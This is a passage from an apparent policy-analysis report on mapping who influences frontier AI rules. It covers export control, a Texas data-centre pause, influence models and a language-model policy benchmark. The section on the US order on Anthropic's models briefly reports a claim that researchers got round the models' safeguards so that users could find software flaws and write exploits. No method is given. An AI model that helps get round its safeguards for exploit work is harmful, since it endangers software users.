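There is no standard list of the relevant policy fields. The ten below are illustrative, and each includes an example decision from 2025 or 2026. Most of the examples are American because many of the leading developers are in the United States. Other countries divide the work differently.

| Field | Deciding body | Lever | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific safety law | State legislature and governor | Duties for developers | California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks (September 2025) |
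| Export control | US Commerce Department | Licences | Order on two Anthropic models (June 2026) |
| National security and procurement | US Defense Department | Power to shut suppliers out of defence work | "Supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic (early 2026) |
| Competition and consumer protection | US Federal Trade Commission | Demands for information, lawsuits | Orders to seven companies about companion chatbots (September 2025) |
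| Copyright | Courts | Rulings and damages | Munich ruling that OpenAI infringed copyright in song lyrics (November 2025) |
| Data protection | National data protection authorities | Orders to stop using personal data | Italy's block on DeepSeek (January 2025) |
| Energy and planning | Utility regulators, grid operators, permitting agencies | Grid connections and permits | Texas pause on data centres (August 2026) |
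| Securities and finance | US Securities and Exchange Commission | Disclosure rules, fraud charges | Charges against the founder of Nate, a shopping app, over claims about its AI (April 2025) |
| Trade | US president | Tariffs | Exemption of computers and chips from "reciprocal" tariffs (April 2025) |
| Labour | Employers and unions | Collective agreements | Deal on consent for digital copies of US video-game performers (July 2025) |

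The Nate case and the performers' agreement had little to do with frontier models, but similar cases and agreements could affect a frontier developer. The list also leaves out some fields. Charity law, for example, mattered in 2025 when the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, because a non-profit controlled the company.

### The US order on Anthropic's models

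On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

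Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Press accounts summarised in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, trace the concern to a US company that had contacted senior officials. The company was worried that researchers had found a way round the safeguards, which would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic, an interested party, replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too.

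The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to inform a company that it needs a licence for items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department fairly regularly sends private "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It objects to the breadth of this letter, which applied to every foreigner in the world.

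Mayer Brown considers the order new in two further ways. If the models themselves were the controlled item, the department was treating a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

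The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both, and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. The withdrawal did not settle whether the department had the power to impose the controls.

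European governments had no part in the decision. The European Commission said it was assessing the practical effects, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, warned that his country had to catch up in AI or face serious security risks. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians as politically far apart as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among those who called for European sovereignty in AI.

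The Commission's own legal powers did little to help it get access to Anthropic's models. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model on the European market, but not override a US export order. DPA's *Minister* (2026) reported that the Commission had been in talks with Anthropic for weeks before the US order. It then had to raise the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls, that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no effective access to Mythos, although Anthropic had invited the agency to use the model.

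### The Texas pause on data centres

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas wrote to the state's Public Utility Commission and to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. He told them to audit every data centre in the connection process before approving any more, and to refuse any project that failed to comply (Abbott, 2026). The audit was to cover the data centres' tax breaks, electricity and water supplies, effects on neighbours, and owners. The main reason he gave was the size of the queue. ERCOT had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand, with around 90% of them from data centres. Some data centres had also failed to comply with an earlier survey of water and power use.

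The same day, ERCOT paused "Batch Zero", its first group study of large power users, and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

Abbott's letter contained no exemptions. The limits came from the way the regulators carried it out and from the reach of the grid:

- Projects between 25 and 75 megawatts were outside Batch Zero. ERCOT planned to send them requests for information, as Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explains, and estimated that they came to about 8,766 megawatts.
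- ERCOT's plan for these requests did not extend to projects below 25 megawatts.
- Existing data centres were not automatically affected, and projects in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid followed a different process, according to Bavto (2026), in *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*.

Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises data-centre companies, stressed that the directive was not a moratorium on development. But Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that ERCOT had said it would not approve any large data centres to come online until after the November elections, so a company with a finished building could still have had to wait for electricity.

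Abbott began a second pause on 21 September by telling the state's environmental commission to stop issuing permits to data centres. That pause ended in mid-November, and SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion project. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that the grid pause had ended. In early December, ERCOT still planned to finish the audit by the 10th and present its findings to the utility commission on the 17th.

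By then Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she intended to keep it in place until lawmakers could write stricter rules. Developers therefore had to take her into account before she took office.

### Whom a map of "AI policy" would have missed

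On 2 June 2026, an executive order set up voluntary cooperation between the US government and industry on releasing frontier models. Ten days later, an official used powers under a different law to shut down Fable 5. An analyst mapping American AI policy in early June could have missed this official. The map might well have started from the executive order, and it would also have included the bodies that test models, since Anthropic had worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

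An entry for "the US government" would have been correct but of little use. The departments of Defense, State and Energy normally help to review export licence applications, so an analyst working from the usual procedure might have added all three. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review of the Anthropic order and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The public evidence suggests that Lutnick and BIS made the decision, although it does not rule out a private instruction from the White House.

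In Texas, the missing names would have been the governor, the utility commissioners and the managers of ERCOT. Abbott's letter does not mention artificial intelligence, so a search of policy documents for that term would have missed it. Searching by what a measure regulates works better. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of government measures, files the Anthropic order under "International trade", so a user who looked only for an AI policy area could miss it. But the tracker also records "ML and AI development" as the activity the order regulates, and filtering by that activity would find it.

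The Commerce Department case is stronger than the Texas one. The department's letter removed two frontier models from use within hours. The Texas pause affected the supply of electricity for computing, and its effect on frontier AI is much harder to judge. Many data centres do not train frontier models, and many of the projects in the queue may never be built. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." The commissioners belong on a map of who can delay a new training site in Texas, but probably not on one for the release rule.

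### Actors in several fields, and the choice of venue

The Commerce Department grants export licences, conducts import investigations that may lead to tariffs on chips, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It needs an entry in each of these three fields, listing its powers there, and perhaps separate entries for its units. The Center has no power to issue export licences, but it reports to the same secretary as the officials who issue them.

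Companies also appear in several fields, and a dispute in one can raise suspicions about another. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, in February according to Just Security and in March according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Just Security reports that this led some observers to speculate that the export order had singled the company out. A map could record that two departments were in dispute with the same company, but showing that one dispute caused the other would require other evidence.

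Actors who can use several fields tend to choose the one where they expect to do best. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described this as venue shopping in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In one of their cases, opponents of nuclear power made progress in the 1970s by turning to courts, state regulators and new committees in Congress instead of the small group of federal bodies that had long supported the industry.

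The customer that sued over the Anthropic order similarly moved an export-control dispute into court. In Texas, people who disliked data centres could complain about water, noise or electricity bills to local officials, legislators and candidates for governor without having to persuade anyone that AI was dangerous. Many of them may have had no view on that. The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws is also partly about venue.

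The policy field where a dispute is handled affects which decisions are possible. A grid operator can refuse a connection but cannot order a safety test. Export law controls who receives a technology, so the June order divided users by nationality even though the reported worry was about weak safeguards. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had only one-off private orders to use. An analyst should therefore note which decisions each field allows and which actors could move a dispute into it.

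### When a field becomes too wide

A map that is too wide would miss very few people, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whom to interview or lobby. Officials in Goldmann's study described AI as a subject that cuts across the work of many ministries. An analyst who took that literally could put most of a government in the policy field, along with power companies, water boards, universities and chatbot users.

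The Texas queue shows how quickly the number of actors can grow. In September ERCOT sorted 735 projects, putting 204 in its top tier and 158 in a second tier for further study, and excluding the other 373 from Batch Zero. Hardly any of the developers could have changed the audit alone, but a trade association that spoke for many of them might have, as might a company whose project the governor particularly wanted. The membership rule would list the association and that company separately and treat the rest as a group.

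To decide which policy fields to map, an analyst can list what a regulatory decision needs to take effect, such as a vote, a licence, a laboratory or money. The analyst then looks for the body that could refuse each of these, and for any body that could reach the same result by another legal route. A field belongs on the map if an actor in it could plausibly change the content or timing of the decision. This depends on judgement, so the analyst should record a reason for including each field.

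AI safety law clearly belongs on the map for the release rule, since it would contain the rule. National security belongs if the tests would use classified information. Export control also belongs after June 2026, because the Commerce Department has shown that it can block a release without waiting for the legislature. Copyright can probably be left out unless the rule requires developers to disclose their training data.

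## Calculating influence from a map, and how accurate the results are

After coding the actors' resources and fields, an analyst still has to estimate each actor's influence over the decision. The quickest way is to give every actor a score. Sociologists and political scientists have also built models that calculate influence from what each actor controls and wants, and a few have tested such models against real decisions. In the largest of these tests, a simple weighted average did about as well as more elaborate methods, and every method made large errors.

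### Scoring actors

A common shortcut converts ratings of low, medium and high to 1, 2 and 3, then multiplies an actor's influence by its interest. Varvasovszky and Brugha kept the two ratings separate in their Hungarian table. If they were multiplied, the Association of Spirit Producers (low interest, high influence) would score 3, as would the National Institute of Alcohol (high interest, low influence) and the National Public Health Institute (low to medium interest, medium influence). A lobby that could block the policy would have the same score as an institute that badly wanted it but could do little about it.

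The tie also depends on how the ratings are coded. They are ordinal, which means that they put actors in order without showing how far apart they are. Coding low, medium and high as 1, 3 and 4 would keep the order just as well. The Public Health Institute would then score 6 and the other two 4. With 1, 2 and 5, the institute would score 3 and the others 5. Changing the coding therefore moves the institute from first to last of the three without any new information about it.

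Adding scores for different resources has a similar problem, because the analyst has to choose weights. Suppose an agency scores 5 for legal authority, 1 for money and 2 for information, and a developer scores 1, 5 and 5. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the agency leads by 3.2 to 3.0. If the analyst moves 10 percentage points from authority to information, the developer leads by 3.4 to 2.9. Both sets of weights seem reasonable, and the analyst can't tell from the ratings which is right.

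Decimals make a score look more precise than it is, since a 3.2 combines only a few judgements on a five-point scale. Adding up the ratings also treats resources as interchangeable, as if enough money could make up for having no vote. Scores are still useful for first sorting a long list of actors, provided the reader can see the ratings behind them, but they are a poor basis for saying that one actor has more influence than another.

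### Coleman's exchange model

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to calculate the weights from what the actors want. His *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) describes actors who control some resources and want others, so they have a reason to trade. An actor is powerful if it controls valuable resources, and a resource is valuable if powerful actors want it. These definitions are circular, but solving two sets of equations together gives both power and value.

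The analyst must first fill in two tables. One gives control, c_ij, which is actor i's share of resource j. The shares of each resource add up to 1. The other gives interest, x_ij, which is the fraction of actor i's total concern that goes to resource j. Each actor's interests also add up to 1, so they show how the actor divides its concern among resources, not how much it cares about the policy overall.

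Actor i's power is then

p_i = Σ_j c_ij v_j

and the value of resource j is

v_j = Σ_i x_ij p_i

The first equation adds up the value of everything an actor controls. In the second, each actor divides its power among the resources it wants, in proportion to its interests. An actor with power of 0.5 and an interest of 0.4 in information allocates 0.2 to information. Because the total amount of each resource is 1, adding up what all the actors allocate to a resource gives its value. The rule that actors divide their power in proportion to their interests comes from a particular assumption about what they try to maximise, and a different assumption would give different equations.

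Only the proportions matter, so analysts usually set total power to 1. The result is a little like network researchers' measures of centrality, but it depends on control and interests rather than on who talks to whom.

### A worked example

The release rule can serve as an example again, this time with three actors, three resources and invented numbers. The legislature has all the legal authority, the developer has most of the technical information, and the three actors share public attention more evenly.

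| Resource | Legislature's control | Developer's control | Coalition's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The legislature mostly wants information, because it has to write a rule that works. The developer and the advocacy coalition mostly want a say in how the legislature uses its authority, though for different purposes.

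| Actor | Interest in authority | Interest in information | Interest in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Developer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Coalition | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Coleman's book includes an iterative method for solving the equations, and a simple version of one works here. Start by pretending that each actor has a third of the power. Authority is then worth (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.5, information 0.3 and attention 0.2. Next, use those values to work out power. The legislature gets 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.59, the developer 0.30 and the coalition 0.11. These new figures change the values, which change the figures for power, and so on. By the fifth round the results have settled, to two decimal places:

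- legislature 0.53, developer 0.34, coalition 0.13;
- authority 0.42, information 0.34, attention 0.24.

The coalition has the largest share of attention but little power, mainly because attention is the least valuable resource. The developer has no authority but still gets about a third of the power, because the legislature wants the developer's knowledge.

Suppose the legislature sets up its own testing laboratory and needs less outside information, so that its interests become 0.5 in authority, 0.2 in information and 0.3 in attention. The developer's power drops from 0.34 to 0.23, although it controls the same resources as before. This puts a number on the first of Emerson's ways out of dependence, which is to need the resource less.

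### Adding an adviser nobody listed

Now suppose the map has left out an adviser who decides how the legislature uses 0.3 of its authority, perhaps because key members follow the adviser's recommendations on technical clauses. The adviser has the same interests as the developer. The legislature's control over authority falls to 0.7, and everything else stays the same. The results become 0.43 for the legislature, 0.31 for the developer, 0.12 for the coalition and 0.14 for the adviser.

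The omitted adviser has slightly more power than the coalition, which was on the map from the start. The developer and the adviser have a combined power of 0.45, more than the legislature's. That total would matter if they worked together, but their similar interests do not prove that they would.

The first set of results showed no sign of the mistake. The calculation had assigned the adviser's share of authority to the legislature, so the three figures still added up to 1, as they do whether or not the table is complete.

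The 0.3 is the weak point. No record would show that an adviser controls 30% of a legislature's authority, and even people who had watched the adviser at work might disagree about it. How real advisers gain such access is a separate matter that needs its own evidence. The best an analyst can do in the calculation is to try several figures:

| Adviser's share of authority | Legislature | Developer | Coalition | Adviser |
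|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The adviser overtakes the coalition when the share reaches about 0.26, so an analyst who can't tell 0.2 from 0.3 can't say which of the two has more power. But the legislature ranks first and the developer second in every row, so those two rankings look fairly safe against this error.

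### What the model takes for granted

The equations assume that actors can trade their resources. Information and campaign money are easy to trade, but authority is harder. The model also calculates how each resource is divided after trading, and in the three-actor example the developer ends up with 57% of the control over authority and the legislature with 25%. A legislature cannot transfer its vote this way, and selling it would be a crime. The figures make sense only if "control" means influence over what the law says, which the legislature might give up clause by clause in return for help with the drafting.

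The simplest form of the model also assumes goods that actors can divide among themselves, such as money, whereas a law either passes or fails. Coleman knew that many political decisions can't be divided, and he gave indivisible events and collective decisions a long chapter. Other chapters add mistrust and the losses that occur when actors can't exchange freely. These extensions make the model more realistic, but each needs data that an outside analyst is unlikely to have.

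The analyst must also know the actors' interests. A company may tell a committee that it mainly wants clear rules when it mainly wants a delay. The analyst could infer interests from the deals that actors made, but couldn't then use the same deals to test the model.

Coercion fits the model badly. Balzer (1992) objects that accounts of power as exchange can deal only indirectly with one actor imposing its will on another, and that calling some of these cases "exchange" seems cynical. The US Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 is an example. Anthropic was not really trading for permission to operate when it received the order, although an analyst could describe that permission as a resource that the department controlled and Anthropic needed.

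The list of actors also has to be complete, or at least have a sensible cutoff, and the adviser example shows what happens if it doesn't. Coleman describes his theory as one of abstract, rational actors, and leaves whether real social systems behave the same way as an empirical question.

### Testing the models on decisions in Brussels

The largest test of such models comes from the European Union. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Thomson, Stokman, Achen and König brought together several teams of researchers, who applied their competing models to the same 162 disputed issues, identified by researchers in 66 European Commission proposals. The issues were routine, such as the wording of health warnings on tobacco and the funding of student exchanges.

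For each issue, experts who had followed the negotiations placed the 15 member states of the time, the Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimated how much each one cared about the issue, which researchers call salience. The models then predicted where on the scale the final decision fell, and the error was the distance between the prediction and the outcome.

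*Evidence with insight*, the book's closing chapter by Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, sorts the models into three families. Procedural models predict outcomes from the formal rules, such as who proposes first and how many votes a decision needs. Bargaining models focus on the negotiations before the vote. Mixed models start with negotiation and then apply the rules. The bargaining models predicted best and the procedural models worst.

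The most accurate model in the book was one of the simplest. It takes the average of the actors' positions, weighted by each actor's power multiplied by its salience:

predicted outcome = Σ (power × salience × position) / Σ (power × salience)

Suppose three governments with equal power want a release rule to require 0, 30 and 100 days of outside testing, and their salience is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The prediction is the average weighted by salience, (0 + 15 + 30) / 1.7, or about 26 days. A plain average would be about 43 days. The weighted average is lower because the government that wants no testing cares most about the issue. If the final rule required 40 days, the prediction would be wrong by about 14 days.

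This formula multiplies two ratings, and the researchers could find out whether that helped because they compared the result with what actually happened. Somebody filling in a scorecard usually can't make that comparison, and a similar multiplication made the Hungarian scores useless.

Achen's chapter, *Evaluating political decision-making models*, found that the weighted average did at least as well as any of the more complicated models. It was still not very accurate. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, recalculated it for all 162 issues, treating every actor as equally powerful, and got a mean error of 22.5 points. The median error was 14.4, so a minority of very bad predictions pushed up the mean. As a rough comparison, always guessing 50 would give a mean error of 25 if the outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, and probably a larger one here,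 because they were not spread evenly and some issues had only two options.

The most interesting result for mapping influence is that weighting actors by formal voting power did not reduce the mean error of the weighted average. The original researchers gave actors equal power when a decision needed unanimity. Otherwise, they used the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often an actor's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. With these weights, the mean error was 23.7, slightly worse than the 22.5 for equal power throughout.

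Bueno de Mesquita offers two reasons for this. EU governments may treat one another with roughly equal respect, and the index counts every possible coalition as equally likely, even between governments that want opposite things. Voting power seems to matter elsewhere in the EU. Schneider and colleagues cite research in which the same index was better than a country's income or the size of its farm sector at explaining how much money it received from the EU budget.

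#### Why compromise predicted so well

Schneider and colleagues think that the averages did well because EU negotiators prefer to agree unanimously even when the rules allow a majority to outvote the rest. Alliances change from issue to issue, so a government that could ignore its neighbour today may need its help next month. A procedural model usually treats each decision in isolation, so it predicts that a majority will take whatever it can get. Schneider and colleagues illustrate the norm of unanimity with a story from Dutch diplomats. In December 2004, when Cyprus was resisting a settlement on when to start membership talks with Turkey, Jacques Chirac told its president, "This is not the way we do business in the EU".

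Two of the models in the book involved trading, and neither did better than the average. In one, pairs of actors swapped concessions on different issues. These deals often moved outcomes further from what other countries wanted, and this harm was about twice as large as the benefits to third parties. In the other, which is closer to Coleman's idea, actors traded power over issues they cared little about for power over issues they cared about more, and then decided by the formal rules. Its average error was high, which is a bad sign for using an exchange model to forecast EU decisions. But it is not a clean test of Coleman's model, because the error could come from the voting stage.

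#### What the EU tests leave out

The researchers studied only proposals that had reached a decision, leaving out those that the Commission withdrew or that governments were still arguing about. This may have made the EU look more consensual than it is. The 100-point scale was also less precise than it looks. Bueno de Mesquita points out that 75% of the outcomes were multiples of 10, and Schneider and colleagues admit that they asked experts to give interval scores to options that could really only be ranked. Some members of the project worried that this could have changed the ranking of the models, while others disagreed. An appendix to *The European Union Decides* checks the experts' judgements against each other and against Council documents, so readers can inspect the data for themselves.

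The models leave out companies and campaign groups. The researchers knew that lobbyists might have shaped what governments wanted, but treated any such influence as having happened before the data began. Suppose a developer persuades a government to oppose testing requirements. The expert records the government's new position, and the model attributes the result to the government. An accurate prediction would therefore not show that the developer lacked influence. Schneider and colleagues mention a comparison of four member states, which found that private interests and the lead ministries were especially important in this early, domestic stage, and that parliaments rarely were.

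The tests are most relevant to a frontier AI rule that the same institutions negotiate, such as an amendment to the AI Act. They suggest that an analyst could make a reasonable first guess from each government's position and how much it cares, but should expect to be very wrong on some issues. They are barely relevant to the Commerce Department's order, which the department issued alone, without negotiating with a known set of voters.

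### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

The best-known accuracy claims in this field belong to Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University. His original model uses the same three inputs as the weighted average: position, potential influence and salience. It then takes the actors two at a time and calculates whether each would gain by challenging the other. If A challenges B, A can expect

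S_B × [P_A × U_win + (1 − P_A) × U_lose] + (1 − S_B) × U_win

S_B is B's salience, which stands for the chance that B resists, and P_A is A's chance of winning if B resists. U_win and U_lose are what A gets from winning and losing. If winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and P_A is 0.6, a challenge is worth 0.84 to A when B's salience is 0.4, and 0.64 when it is 0.9. A powerful actor that isn't paying attention is therefore a fairly easy target. The model compares the value of a challenge with what A could expect from doing nothing, and repeats the comparison for every pair of actors in both directions.

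Stanley Feder, who evaluated the model's use at the CIA, reported that it was accurate about 90% of the time across more than 1,700 cases. Bueno de Mesquita himself writes that the meaning of this figure is less clear than he would like, because most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. Another researcher, Kesten Green, objected that the government analysts who supplied the model's data were also right about 90% of the time.

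Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had overlooked the rest of Feder's results. The model predicted the exact outcome in about 60% of cases, the analysts about half as often, and the model was right in the cases Feder examined where the two disagreed. If so, the calculation got more out of the analysts' knowledge than they did themselves, which would be a good reason to use one. But outsiders can't easily check work done inside the CIA. The 90% accuracy that both reached also suggests that the general direction of many of these decisions was not hard to foresee.

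The model was also difficult to check. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011) complained that the open literature contained no clear statement of it, despite newspaper articles, books and a television documentary called "The New Nostradamus", so they had to piece it together from scattered publications.

In the EU tests, the old model did only a little better than the procedural models. It had done about as well as its rivals in a smaller trial in 1994, and Schneider and colleagues attributed that result to luck. Bueno de Mesquita argues that his model suits disputes in which actors threaten each other, and that the EU is unusually cooperative. In 2011 he tested a new, more complicated model on the same issues. It adds an input called resolve, which measures how much an actor prefers holding its position to reaching an agreement.

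| Method, with equal power for all actors | Median error on 162 issues | Mean error on 162 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of positions | 14.4 | 22.5 |
| Median position | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's old model | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's new model | 12.7 | 22.8 |

The new model is clearly more accurate than the old one and about as accurate as the weighted average. He also cites a bargaining model that Gerald Schneider, Daniel Finke and Stefanie Bailer tested in 2010, which had a mean error of 19.5 on the same issues. So some elaborate models may be more accurate than the weighted average, but only by a few points.

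The 162 issues had no data on resolve, so Bueno de Mesquita gave every actor the middle value of 50. For nine other issues he had experts' estimates of resolve, and on those the new model's mean error was 8.9 points, against 11.8 for the weighted average. When he replaced the estimates with 50, the new model's error rose to about 22. Knowing the actors' resolve seems to have made the model much more accurate, but nine issues are far too few to be sure.

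He also looked separately at 37 issues on which the EU had no existing policy to fall back on if talks failed, where he expected harder bargaining. On these issues, the new model had a mean error of 16.9, compared with 19.4 for the weighted average. Rules for frontier AI often lack an existing policy too, which is some reason to think models of conflict might suit them. However, these were ordinary EU issues with known voters, and he was testing his own model on decisions that had already been made.

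The new model did worse with the mixture of equal power and voting index, where its mean error on the full set was 25.8. An analyst studying the release rule would learn more from careful interviews about positions, salience and resolve than from a more refined calculation of power.

### Language models and AI bills

None of those tests involved AI policy. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do some of an analyst's work on AI rules. It used 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents, along with lobbying disclosures, company filings and similar records. In the main tests, models had to predict whether a measure would pass, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. The test measures dated from 2024 or later, and the correct answers came from human labels or official records.

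#### Will the bill pass?

Of the 558 AI-related bills in the US congressional records that Le and colleagues used, 14 became law, so always predicting failure would have been right more than 97% of the time. They therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions among measures that passed and the share among those that failed, so that always predicting failure scores only 0.50.

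| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction only, with no language model | 0.86 |
| The bill | 0.80 |
| The bill and the events that led up to it | 0.89 |
| The title only, on 329 US bills | 0.51 to 0.55 |

Predictions based only on where a measure came from did better than a language model that had read about the bill. Adding earlier events put the model slightly ahead, by 0.03. The most worrying result is in the last row, where Le and colleagues used titles alone because the summaries gave away the outcome for most of the US bills. Without those clues, the models did little better than chance. A title contains little information, so this doesn't prove that language models can't forecast legislation, but it does make the higher scores weak evidence that they can.

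The models' training data may also have included the answers. The main model, a version of GPT-3.5 supposedly trained on data up to September 2021, still got four of six facts right about outcomes from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six right. A much better test will come after the US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027, when the researchers plan to score 68 predictions they set aside about bills that were still pending.

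#### Whom does the bill affect?

Finding the affected stakeholders is closer to drawing a map, and the models were not very good at it. Le and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 without special training. A much smaller model scored 0.62 after the researchers trained it on their own records, but it only had to choose from 12 broader groups. Two larger models without that training scored 0.39 and 0.40 on the same 12 groups, so the training probably did help.

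Asking a model to play each stakeholder in turn and say whether the bill affected it lowered F1 to between 0.25 and 0.28, because the models answered "yes" too often. Normally, only about five of the 34 groups were affected. An analyst who asked every organisation whether it had a stake in the release rule might also get too many yeses.

The models were better at judging whether a measure would help or harm a stakeholder once they were told that the stakeholder was affected, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.77 on that task. Predicting what the stakeholder would then do in public was much harder, with a best score of 0.25, compared with 0.12 for assuming that everyone would comply.

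All of these models are well behind the frontier of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. In an earlier version of the test with 18 groups, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.71 at finding affected stakeholders, compared with 0.66 for GPT-3.5. That is a small gain for a much newer model, and it may have memorized some of the answers.

#### What the simulations and tests miss

Le and colleagues also had language models play companies and governments that could propose deals to one another. In a run about the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power, the simulated Nvidia and Microsoft chose each other as partners. Both companies did contribute to the pilot, Nvidia $30 million and Microsoft $20 million. But according to the record, six firms made separate commitments to the federal programme, and there was no deal between these two.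 The simulation picked the right contributors but missed the federal programme's role in bringing them together.

In another run, 13 simulated actors negotiated over the US chip export controls of 2022. They formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the researchers told each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The result depended heavily on the instructions, so it is weak evidence about what real governments and companies would do.

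The main tests measure whom a rule affects, not who could change it. The answers also come from public documents, which Le and colleagues acknowledge record lobbying and lawsuits better than private negotiation. The adviser in the worked example would not be among the 34 groups, so a language model could get a perfect score without finding that person.

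## What published maps of AI governance actors include and leave out

An analyst listing the actors for the release rule can start from the maps of AI governance that several groups have published. Six maps from 2022 to 2026 give a fair idea of what is available. Only one sorts actors by anything close to the resources they control, and none sorts them by policy field. The maps have different gaps, but most of these gaps result from how the makers found entries or what they counted as an entry.

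### What the six maps cover

Mapping AI's *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, still a beta version in 2026, covers people and groups who could shape AI policy in the United States. Its twelve categories are frontier labs, infrastructure and computing companies, deployers and platforms, AI safety groups, think tanks, government, academics, venture capital, labour and civil society, ethics and rights groups, media, and philanthropies. Anyone can propose an entry or a "resource", which here means reading material such as an influential essay. The team reviews each proposed entry by hand and uses AI-assisted research to check and expand it.

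Mapping AI's *About this project* describes a working group, including a political strategist, an economist and a housing expert, that wants to base a coordinated policy agenda on the map before the 2028 presidential election. The group's main concern is who captures the value of American innovation. This political aim helps to explain what the entries record, though it doesn't make them wrong. They cover an actor's stance on regulation, its view of how dangerous AI is, and when it expects AI to match human abilities in general. These answers are more useful for finding allies than for finding out who could block the release rule.

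The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, has published two maps. *EU AI Act Stakeholder Map* (Pliauskaite, 2024) shows the bodies that carry out the AI Act, from the European Commission down to national market surveillance authorities, and lists each one's duties under headings such as enforcement and advice. *Mapping and Understanding the AI Governance Ecosystem* (Casovan and Sentinella, 2025) covers AI governance in general. Its diagram groups 15 types of actor, including regulators, investors and auditors, by what they do. Legislators and regulators, for example, are among those that "set rules".

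An older map, from 2022, divides AI governance into 17 activities, such as lobbying, lawmaking, setting standards and corporate compliance, and gives typical actors for each. It links the activities into three pathways: laws that reach developers through regulators and company policy, norms that companies agree on among themselves, and changes that employees or investors push for inside one company. The map is now mostly of historical interest. It describes the AI Act as a proposal still under negotiation, and its first example of a research centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

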